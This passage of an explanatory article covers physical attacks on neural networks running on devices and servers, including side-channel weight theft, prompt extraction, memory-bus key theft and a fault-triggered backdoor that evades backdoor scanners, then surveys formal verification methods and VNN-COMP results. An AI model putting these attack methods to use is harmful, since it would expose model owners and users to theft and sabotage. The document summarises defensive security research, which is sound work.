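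A thief may not need exact weights. The copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 measurements matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, though even 150,000 measurements didn't recover every weight exactly. A thief who recovers only the first few layers can also train the rest with less data than training from scratch needs.

Noise makes these attacks much harder. Even a little noise raised the number of measurements needed about a hundredfold. With noise as strong as in the *BarraCUDA* experiments, the first layer alone required more than 10 million measurements. Nobody has yet stolen a complete trained network of realistic depth from an edge device this way.

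Attacks are also improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia's GPUs that do most of the computation in current networks. They needed fewer measurements than *BarraCUDA* because they combined several totals that depend on the same weight. They also point out that an owner who adapts a public language model often trains only a small set of new weights, so a thief only has to recover those.

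In the same study, the researchers detected emissions related to the computation from a desktop GPU 100 centimetres away, through glass. This test was exploratory, and their main recovery of weights used a probe close to the chip.

### The network's layout and the user's data

*BarraCUDA* starts from a known network layout, meaning the type, size and order of the layers. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered layouts from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator with a secret internal design. The attacker runs candidate layers on the same kind of chip and compares their emissions with a recording of the unknown network, one layer at a time.

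Each layer has 5,530 possible configurations and takes about three hours to identify, so a 75-layer network would take around nine days. Across 18 real networks, the method recovered 99.91% of the settings on average and got 14 networks entirely right. A typical mistake was reading a layer of 965 units as 963. The researchers reported the problem to Google. Their method doesn't recover weights, and they had to assume the attacker could guess some of the connections between layers.

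Emissions can reveal the user's data as well. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers inputs from the same accelerator, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers extracting users' prompts and the model's output from language models on devices. Running the model locally keeps this data from a server's operator, but someone with a probe beside the device could still recover it.

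Some side channels don't require physical access. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes attacks by customers who share a cloud server with the victim. These customers can work out the layout of the victim's neural network by measuring how it uses the processor's shared cache, or how long the GPU takes to switch between customers.

### Masking

Masking splits a secret number into random shares and computes on each share separately. Suppose the secret weight is 3, the input is 7, and arithmetic is modulo 100. The chip picks a random number, 45, as one share and uses 58 as the other, because they add up to 103, which is 3 modulo 100. It multiplies each share by 7, which gives 15 and 6 modulo 100. These add up to 21, the correct product.

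The chip picks new shares for every run, so guessing that the weight is 3 doesn't help an attacker predict the emissions from either multiplication. The attacker can still combine the emissions from both shares, but this normally takes far more measurements, and the chip can use three or more shares to make it even harder.

Masking with two shares at least doubles the number of multiplications the chip does. Activation functions have a higher overhead, because ReLU depends on whether a number is negative and neither share shows this on its own. Designers need special circuits that work out the sign without combining the shares. Masking therefore suits new chips, but a company can't add those circuits to an accelerator it has already sold.

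*BarraCUDA* suggests a defence with less overhead for 16-bit networks, which starts the running total at the unit's constant b instead of at zero. The attacker then has to guess the constant and the first weight together, which raises the number of guesses from about 35,000 to more than a billion. The defence doesn't work for the 8-bit networks in the study because they store the constant in a different format.

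### Shuffling

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications on every run. If a unit has nine weights, the attacker's measurement at a given moment belongs to the right weight only one time in nine, so the correlation falls to about a ninth. The number of measurements needed is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many. Adding together the emissions from all nine moments reduces this to about nine times as many.

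Shuffling mainly adds the time needed to generate random numbers and look up weights in a changing order, which is small on a microcontroller. *BarraCUDA* also suggests shuffling for GPUs. Kurian and colleagues disagree, because GPUs and TPUs do many multiplications at once and shuffling assumes they happen in sequence. Shuffling would probably be least effective on these accelerators, which device makers prefer.

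### Constant-time code

Ordinary code for an activation function can take different amounts of time for different inputs. A ReLU that branches on the sign of its input reveals that sign to anyone who can time it accurately enough. Different activation functions also take different amounts of time, which reveals part of the network's architecture.

Adding random delays doesn't hide differences in running time. If one function takes 20 steps longer than another, the difference remains after averaging over many runs. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) tested random delays and found that an attacker with reference measurements could still identify the functions (*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*).

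They instead wrote code that does the same work for every input. Where ordinary code would choose between two results, theirs computes both and uses a pattern of all 1s or all 0s to keep one and erase the other. For curved functions such as sigmoid, the code uses a fixed formula of additions, multiplications and one division. On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, all five functions they tested took 108 clock cycles for every input, and a version with only three functions took 88.

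The fixed formulas were faster than the standard mathematical library. ReLU becomes slower, because it normally needs only a comparison and the code has to add dummy arithmetic to make it take as long as the others. Developers also have to check the compiled program, since the compiler may put the jumps back to save time. Constant-time code hides only timing, so an attacker can still measure the strength of the chip's emissions during those 108 cycles.

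### Several versions of every layer

Masking needs special hardware, and shuffling needs control over the order of operations. A company that uses a finished accelerator has neither. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for the Edge TPU that changes only how the model is trained.

The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each at random every time it runs the network. Three versions of each of 10 layers give 59,049 possible networks. To make the versions interchangeable, the training program picks a random combination for each small batch of examples and updates only the weights in that combination. It also penalises similarity between versions of a layer, because switching between nearly identical weights would hide very little.

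The Edge TPU can't execute a conditional instruction such as "if the random number is 2, use version 2". For many layers, the device instead runs every version and multiplies the unneeded results by zero. This makes the defence much slower, as the table shows.

| Network | Versions | Accuracy without and with the defence | Time per run | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 layers | 2 | 96.6% and 97.2% | 2.2 and 7.5 ms | 0.49 and 1.11 MB |
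| Handwritten digits, 2 layers | 8 | 96.6% and 96.1% | 2.2 and 11.3 ms | 0.49 and 2.10 MB |
| Small photographs, 6 layers | 2 | 72.4% and 71.9% | 2.2 and 5.7 ms | 1.13 and 2.33 MB |
| EfficientNet, first 2 layers protected | 3 | 87.4% and 87.1% | 19.5 and 62.0 ms | 5.46 and 5.69 MB |

To measure leakage, the researchers recorded the chip's emissions many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, then compared the two sets with a statistical test. A score above 4.5 is the usual sign that the emissions depend on the data. With two versions, the peak score of the digit network's second layer fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's peak only fell from 155 to 152. With eight versions and a much stronger penalty for similarity, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, though its peak was still slightly above that threshold, and the first layer peaked at 42.

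The researchers say this brings the majority of a neural network below the threshold with an accuracy change of less than 1%. But the first layer has 78,400 weights and the second has 1,000, so almost 99% of the weights are in the layer that stayed above the threshold. They attribute the first layer's score to the changing inputs rather than the weights, which is plausible, but this test can't distinguish between the two.

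The result also depends on the number of recordings. The test with eight versions used 20,000, and the score grows with the square root of that number if the leak stays the same. A score of 4 with 20,000 recordings would become about 49 with the 3 million that *BarraCUDA* needed at most on the newer Jetson board. The defence makes an attack harder, but a score below 4.5 in this test doesn't mean that an attacker who collects more recordings would fail.

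### Double Strike

Any defence that relies on random choices becomes much weaker if the attacker can see which choices the chip made. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) uses this to break MACPruning, an approximation-based defence that randomly skips input pixels with little effect on the answer. Skipping pixels misaligns the recordings and hides which products went into a total, which was supposed to make the number of measurements needed grow exponentially.

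The code first checks whether a pixel is important and, if it isn't, checks a random bit to decide whether to skip it. These paths take different amounts of time and leave recognisable patterns in the chip's power use, so an attacker can label each pixel as important, unimportant but used, or skipped. The attacker can then realign the recordings and apply the usual statistics.

On a microcontroller, the researchers targeted the first eight weights of each unit in the input layer and recovered 96% of the important ones. Using a further leak from the processor, they recovered up to 100% of the unimportant weights they targeted. They wrote their own version of MACPruning because its designers hadn't released their code, so the original may leave different patterns.

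Constant-time code would remove those patterns, but Casalino and colleagues argue that MACPruning would still be vulnerable. It never skips important pixels, so they always contribute to the total, and an attacker can find them from that regularity. Networks with several versions of each layer may have a similar weakness. If an attacker could sort the recordings by version, they could attack each version as if it were unprotected, and recovering one version of every layer is enough to make a working copy.

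### Faults

An attacker can also change what the chip computes. A brief drop in the supply voltage, a disturbed clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser can change a stored bit or make the processor skip an instruction. Rowhammer, a related attack that needs only software, flips bits in some memory chips by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows.

In the common 32-bit format, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which swamps every other number in the sum. In the 8-bit format from the earlier quantisation example, no single flip can change a weight by more than about 0.5. Quantised networks should therefore survive single faults better. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews one experiment that found this for electromagnetic pulses.

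The same review covers work showing that most models have at least one weight that, if corrupted, reduces accuracy by more than 90%. In another experiment, disturbing the clock ended the softmax calculation after the first category, so the device gave the same answer for every input.

Faults also threaten secure boot, because a chip that skips the signature check will run any program. Raspberry Pi held a public contest to extract a secret from the fuses of its RP2350 chip, and several of the winning entries announced in January 2025 used faults.

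A device can detect many faults by adding a checksum to each layer. Suppose unit A has weights (2, 1) and unit B has (1, 3). The developer adds a third unit with weights (3, 4), the sum of the other two. For the inputs 2 and 3, the three units give 7, 11 and 18, and the device checks that 7 + 11 = 18. If a fault turns the 7 into 39, the check fails. This adds one unit to a layer that may have hundreds, so it takes much less computation than running the network twice. An attacker who can time two faults precisely could still use the first to disturb the calculation and the second to skip the check.

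### A fault that triggers a backdoor

Most fault attacks only make a network perform worse, which its owner may notice. Hommes and colleagues used a fault to make a network give an answer the attacker chose. Their attack starts with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone with access to the model trains into it. A backdoor's trigger is usually something in the input, such as a sticker on a road sign. In this attack, it is a particular pattern of changed numbers inside the network, which appears only when a physical fault hits the chip at the right moment.

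The researchers first studied how faults change the numbers when the chip copies data or computes weighted sums, then trained networks with a backdoor that responds to those changes. On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running two small image classifiers, both electromagnetic pulses and voltage disturbances could trigger the backdoor. Without a fault, the networks behaved normally.

A backdoor triggered by a hardware fault is difficult to detect before the device is in use. A device maker who received the model from a supplier would sign it like any other, and no test input would reveal the backdoor, because the trigger isn't in the input. The attack evaded representative programs that search for backdoors. Some of these programs were adapted to find it, but this required strong assumptions about which fault the attacker would use.

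The attacker needs access to the model before the company installs it and must be at the device during the attack. The researchers suggest that such a backdoor could make a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but they didn't test it on a car. A door camera or a shared payment terminal is a more likely target, since an attacker can stand next to it. A checksum should catch faults in the weighted sums, but not those that change the data before the layer uses it.

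### Reading a server's memory bus

The protected servers that help phones run larger models are also vulnerable to physical attack. Their processors encrypt everything they send to the memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that put a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM used parts costing about $50, and the other two attacks cost less than $1,000 each.

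All three exploit the fact that large servers encrypt the same value at the same memory address to the same ciphertext every time. Adding a fresh counter to every write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store and check counters for hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the bus. An observer can't decrypt the data but can see when a value repeats. When a program signs a message, it repeatedly writes one of a few possible values to memory, depending on a secret number. An observer who has learned which ciphertext stands for which value can recover that number piece by piece and calculate the signing key. Battering RAM instead interferes with the bus, redirecting the processor to ciphertexts the attacker chooses.

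WireTap extracted the attestation key of a server with Intel's SGX. TEE.fail did the same for newer servers with faster memory and also defeated AMD's equivalent. It then used the stolen keys to make an unprotected AI program appear to run under the protection of Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their designs don't cover attackers with physical access to the memory.

An attacker who steals a server's attestation key can make any computer pass as a protected server, because signatures made with the key pass a phone's check. The maker can revoke the key, but only after it learns of the theft. A physical attack on one server can therefore undermine trust in services running on machines that were never attacked.

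A data centre's operator can open its servers more easily than anyone else, so attestation protects less against the operator than against someone attacking over the network. Apple's expanded service uses Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the pairing that TEE.fail targeted, but its two-vendor rule should prevent an attack with only one stolen key. Apple also certifies server keys, so a key from a second-hand server bought online would fail the phone's check.

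## Proving that a trained network meets a specification

A network can misread an adversarial input even if its device keeps the model secret, runs only signed software and survives every physical attack. Testing can't rule this out because there are too many inputs to try. If an attacker can move each of the wake-word network's 1,960 features up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2¹⁹⁶⁰ combinations, a number with about 590 digits.

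A verifier takes a network and a specification, which states precisely what the outputs must satisfy for a given set of inputs. It analyzes the set as a whole and either proves that the network meets the specification, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks it), or runs out of time.

### Two specifications

The most common specification is local robustness, which is defined for a limit ε and one picture that the network classifies correctly, say as a cat. The network meets it if "cat" keeps the highest score for every picture whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. With ten classes, the verifier subtracts each of the nine other scores from the score for "cat" and tries to prove that all nine differences stay above zero for every such picture.

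The other classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. A network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

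Engineers wrote ten rules for these networks. According to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, the sixth is that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formal version is much narrower, covering only intruders that are 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, are not roughly straight ahead, and have a heading within a third of a degree of directly opposite to the aircraft's own.

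An ACAS Xu rule covers a region of situations without anyone having to list them, whereas a robustness proof applies only near one known input.

### Interval bounds

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how verifiers work:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), for x between −1 and 1

The specification is that f(x) never exceeds 0.6. It holds because f is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1. A person can see this from a graph, but a function with thousands of inputs can't be graphed.

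The simplest method, interval propagation, computes the lowest and highest value that each unit could have:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) also lies between 0 and 1.
3. The largest possible difference is 1 − 0 = 1.

The true maximum is at most 1, but the specification requires at most 0.6, so this bound neither proves the specification nor gives a counterexample. The bound is loose because interval propagation doesn't account for both units depending on the same x. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1, and the second is 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so no single x gives both values.

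Interval bound propagation takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network. But the looseness in each layer's bounds carries into the next, so in a deep network the final bounds are usually far too wide to prove anything unless the developer trained the network with them in mind.

### Linear bounds

A better method keeps x in the formula by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that is always above it or always below it. Between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(x). The second unit is subtracted, so the verifier needs a line that is never above it, and b(2x − 1) works for any slope b from 0 to 1. Together they give

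f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − b(2x − 1) = (0.5 − 2b)x + 0.5 + b

A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so the verifier only has to check x = −1 and x = 1. With b = 0 the bound is 1, the same as with intervals, and with b = 1 it is 3, which is worse. The best slope is b = 0.25, where the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75.

CROWN, a method from 2018, computes linear bounds like these for a whole network, layer by layer, using a quick rule to choose the slopes. A common rule picks 0 when the unit's range extends further below zero than above it, as here (−3 to 1), and would get the useless bound of 1. α-CROWN improves the slopes, called α, step by step, much as training improves weights. Here it would find 0.25. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any moment without risking a false proof. MathWorks notes that α-CROWN needs more memory and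 time than CROWN.

Even the best slope leaves the bound at 0.75, so the proof still fails. Several other verifiers use geometric shapes called zonotopes or star sets, which also capture how units depend on the same inputs.

### Branch and bound

The remaining looseness comes from the first unit, since no single straight line fits a bent function well. The verifier can remove the bend by treating negative and positive x separately:

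1. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0.
2. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs exactly x. The bound becomes x − b(2x − 1) = (1 − 2b)x + b, and with b = 0.5 this is 0.5 for every x.

Both results are below 0.6, which proves the specification. If one half had failed, the verifier would have split it again. This method, called branch and bound, always finishes on a ReLU network given enough time, because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unit's sum, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs.

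ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can repeatedly halve the range of one input. That doesn't work for a small colour picture made of 3,072 numbers, because halving every range once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers split on the units instead, with one branch where a unit's sum is positive and one where it is negative. In the example, splitting on the first unit is the same as splitting on x. Deep in a network, "this sum is negative" is a complicated condition on the inputs, and the verifier needs a way to use it.

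β-CROWN, from 2021, adds the condition to the bound. Suppose the verifier splits on the second unit and looks at the branch where 2x − 1 is at most 0. There f(x) = ReLU(x), and the line (x + 1)/2 still reaches 1 at x = 1, although x = 1 isn't in this branch. Since 1 − 2x is never negative in the branch, the verifier can add any positive multiple β of it and the bound stays true. With β = 0.25, the bound is (x + 1)/2 + 0.25(1 − 2x), which is 0.75 for every x.

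The other branch also gives 0.75, so this split gained nothing, while a split on the first unit proved the specification at once. Much of the work on branch and bound therefore goes into choosing what to split. The verifier could also have used the split better. In the first branch x is at most 0.5, so the line above ReLU(x) only has to cover x from −1 to 0.5. Redrawing it as (x + 1)/3 lowers the bound to 0.5. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique called Clip-and-Verify that tightens ranges inside the network in this way. The technique's developers report that it can cut the running time on one group of control problems by more than half.

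The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods and runs them on a GPU. With the settings MathWorks uses for ACAS Xu, it processes up to 1,000 pieces at a time. Verifiers also search for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, since one is enough to show that the network violates the specification. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also use a general optimisation program. The verifier NeuralSAT records combinations of signs it has ruled out so that it doesn't explore them again in another branch.

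In the 2026 competition, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple used an attack and linear bounds without any splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu cases in which the rule holds, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

### Reluplex and the worst case

ACAS Xu became the standard test in 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues published the verifier Reluplex. Reluplex extended the simplex method, which solves linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units, and it delayed splitting a unit for as long as possible. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and some cases never finished.

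The Reluplex paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by encoding 3-SAT problems as networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 when B is true and A and C are false, which is the only way this clause can fail, and 0 otherwise. One such unit per clause detects every failure.

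A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. The function f from the example rules these out, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. So if the sum of f over all the variables is zero, every variable is 0 or 1. The specification is that no input makes both the clause units and this sum zero. A counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof of the specification shows that the puzzle has no solution.

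A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems that reduce to 3-SAT. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. Verification is no harder than 3-SAT, because someone who knows which units are on at a counterexample can find it quickly with linear programming. These results and the bounds above assume exact arithmetic on real numbers.

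In the worst case, a verifier might have to check every combination of signs, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, a good bound settles huge numbers of these combinations together. The competition uses 186 pairs of network and rule, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, and α,β-CROWN took around two seconds on many of them. The networks broke the rule in 47 cases.

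### The annual competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal price. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns zero. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and the others get a proportional score. A tool's final result is the sum of its benchmark scores.

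In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks, so the maximum score was 1,600. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 main benchmarks, so the maximum was 2,400.

| Tool | 2025 score | Wrong in 2025 | 2026 score | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
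| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,000.5 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 10 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 450.8 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 955 |

Some counterexamples failed on other hardware, so the organisers also rescored the 2025 contest with a tiny tolerance. The top four places stayed the same.

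The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new entry that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It gave no wrong answers and settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. An older tool from their university, nnenum, came eleventh.

Agate's wrong answers were invalid counterexamples, caused by a late bug in the code that writes them out. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof is more serious because it could let a faulty network into a product.

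Without the penalty for wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have scored about 140 points more in 2026 and beaten PyRAT to third place. But a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero, so once the score reaches zero, further wrong answers don't lower it.

### Proofs that nobody can contradict

The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of soundness than they appear to be in the table.

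Guessing can still gain points despite the penalty. A tool that claims a proof whenever it is more than 94% sure will gain points on average, since 0.94 × 10 is more than 0.06 × 150. SobolBox takes roughly this approach. It samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that the specification holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. On a 2026 benchmark of image generators, the best tools proved eight specifications, found counterexamples to 12, and left one undecided. SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, presumably including the undecided specification.

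ACT claimed to prove all 200 specifications for two small vision transformers, networks that apply the attention step of language models to images, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and PyRAT 70. This may be a real advance, but a program that always answered "proved" would probably have got the same score, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the pictures for which a strong attack found a counterexample. ACT's lead on this harder type of network is also surprising because it proved only 35 specifications on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127.

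Two benchmarks deal with this directly. One consists of 3-SAT puzzles turned into networks, as in the NP-completeness argument. Half of the puzzles have a solution. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, and α,β-CROWN gave its only one.

A company that has to rely on a proof should therefore run at least two verifiers that share little code. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

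### Training a network to be easier to verify

A developer can also change the network so that simple bounds are enough. In the example, halving the first unit's contribution gives 0.5 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). Interval propagation then gives an upper bound of 0.5, which proves the specification without linear bounds or splits. But the change also lowers the network's output at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.25. If 0.5 was the right answer there, the network has become less accurate.

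In certified training, the program computes interval bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs within ε of each training example, and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer. Strict use of this penalty reduces accuracy a lot, so current methods combine it with ordinary training on adversarial examples.

Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, one of these methods. Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 allows a change of up to two steps to each value. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object and TinyImageNet has 200. Proved accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved the network robust.

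| Pictures and limit | Network | Accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Good networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 classify more than 95% of the pictures correctly. The network with a guarantee at 8/255, a change that people barely notice, misclassifies about four pictures in ten even without an attack, so the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy.

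The first two rows also show that the verifier's time limit affects the comparison. The verifier proved 66.0% of pictures safe for the standard network and 60.3% for the wide one, but it ran out of time on twice as many pictures for the wide network. If all the undecided pictures were safe, the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. Across all six networks in the study, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, using 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

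### How large a network can be

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of those problems let only one pixel change. It also settled 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million weights and only five inputs. But it settled only 123 of 200 problems on the two vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 weights each.

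The number of units that can switch between on and off within the input set matters more. A ReLU adds no looseness if its sum stays positive or stays negative for every input in the set. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks to compute exactly the same function with more units that can switch. PyRAT solved 94 of the benchmark's 120 problems, which include some of the original networks.

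Jakuš and Džapo's wake-word network has only about twice as many learned parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its layout implies roughly 76,000 ReLU units, compared with 300 in the ACAS Xu network. A verifier could probably check the wake-word network against very small changes to a recording, because most of its units wouldn't switch between active and inactive. Larger changes would be much harder to check.

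Transformers add a difficulty because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and softmax divides them, so the verifier needs bounds for curved functions of several variables. Splitting on signs never makes these functions exactly linear. The transformer benchmark uses networks shrunk to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and it replaces one type of layer with another that is easier to verify. These networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the specifications allow changes of 1/255. Llama-3-8B has about 100,000 times as many weights, and the tools in the competition cannot produce a proof about a whole language model of that size.

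### Small neighbourhoods of known inputs

A robustness proof covers one picture and its close neighbours. It doesn't apply to the next picture the camera takes, or to changes such as a shadow, a different camera angle or a sticker, which alter many pixels by far more than 2/255. Proved accuracy on 10,000 test pictures suggests how often a proof would succeed on similar new ones, but a guarantee for a particular new picture requires running the verifier on it. This can take many minutes on a GPU, which is far too slow for a car. The proof would also show only that the answer is stable, so a network that mistakes a dog for a cat in one picture and all its close neighbours still meets the specification.

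Some benchmarks try to describe more realistic changes. MetaRoom covers tiny movements of a robot's camera, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark calculates the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and lets every pixel vary independently within that range. This includes pictures that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real view. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 specifications and found counterexamples to six.

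Another approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the one being checked. The generator turns a few numbers into a picture, and the specification covers a range of those numbers. In one benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits, and the leading tools settled all 72 cases. In another, it turns four numbers into a camera image for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Two of the numbers describe the aircraft's position and direction, and the other two describe changes in its surroundings. The proof then covers whole ranges of positions, but only for images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a real taxiway with a puddle that the generator can't draw.

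### Writing specifications for perception

The ACAS Xu rules are possible because each input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "distance greater than 12,000 feet" as a condition on one number. Other control problems are similar. One competition benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six measurements each, and requires proofs that a safety condition holds everywhere in the permitted range. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. The specifications for these networks include monotonicity, for example that predicted life should never increase as signs of wear get worse.

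Specifications are harder to write for inputs from a camera or microphone. A carmaker wants every picture of a stop sign to get the label "stop", but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values are pictures of a stop sign, which is why the car needs a neural network. The wake-word detector has the same problem because no formula describes all the sounds that contain "Marvin".

Engineers therefore check the part of the specification they can express, robustness around examples, and even this can be informative. One benchmark uses compact road-sign classifiers that store most of their weights as +1 or −1, which suits small devices. The best one correctly classifies 96.5% of German test signs. The verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the benchmark's 45 specifications, and no tool proved any of the 45.

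The safeNLP benchmark checks classifiers that recognise two kinds of message, one of which is someone asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the resulting points and required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere inside it. The box contains many points that don't correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Verifiers found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 specifications, but without a way to turn points back into sentences, it is hard to tell how many correspond to something a user could type.

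Even when the inputs have clear meanings, a developer can prove the wrong statement. The ACAS Xu networks take scaled distances, calculated by subtracting 19,791 from the distance in feet and dividing by 60,261, so 12,000 feet becomes about −0.13. MathWorks has to rescale both the network and the specification, because its copies of the networks use a different convention from the competition's. A developer who forgot to rescale could get a valid proof about the wrong distances.

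Verifiers read specifications written in the VNN-LIB language. Its first version had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own reader, and the readers differed in small ways. That version also couldn't express comparisons between two runs of the same network, which monotonicity requires. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, fixes both problems. The 2026 contest used it for 50 new monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

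Even a better language describes only the numbers that go into and come out of a network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls the statements that current tools check "properties" rather than specifications. Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2025) lay out what a full argument would need. An engineer would first state the requirement in real-world terms, such as two aircraft staying apart, and prove that it follows from some condition on the network together with the code that converts sensor readings and advice. The engineer would then prove that this condition follows from a statement about the network's raw numbers, and a verifier would check only that statement. The slides give no method for the middle step, only a row of question marks.

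## Whether the proof still holds on the device

A verifier normally proves properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the device runs a slightly different network. Its chip rounds after almost every operation, a compiler has rearranged the operations, and the accelerator may add numbers in a different order. On small devices, quantisation has also changed the weights. Any of these differences can invalidate a proof.

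### How the order of a sum changes the answer

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so a chip rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers then give different sums in different orders:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

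Neural networks mostly add long lists of products, and accelerators split each list among many parallel circuits, so the order of the additions depends on the chip and its software. *TAO* (2025), which presents a way to check computations done on other people's hardware, also lists merged operations and scheduling as reasons one network gives slightly different results on different systems.

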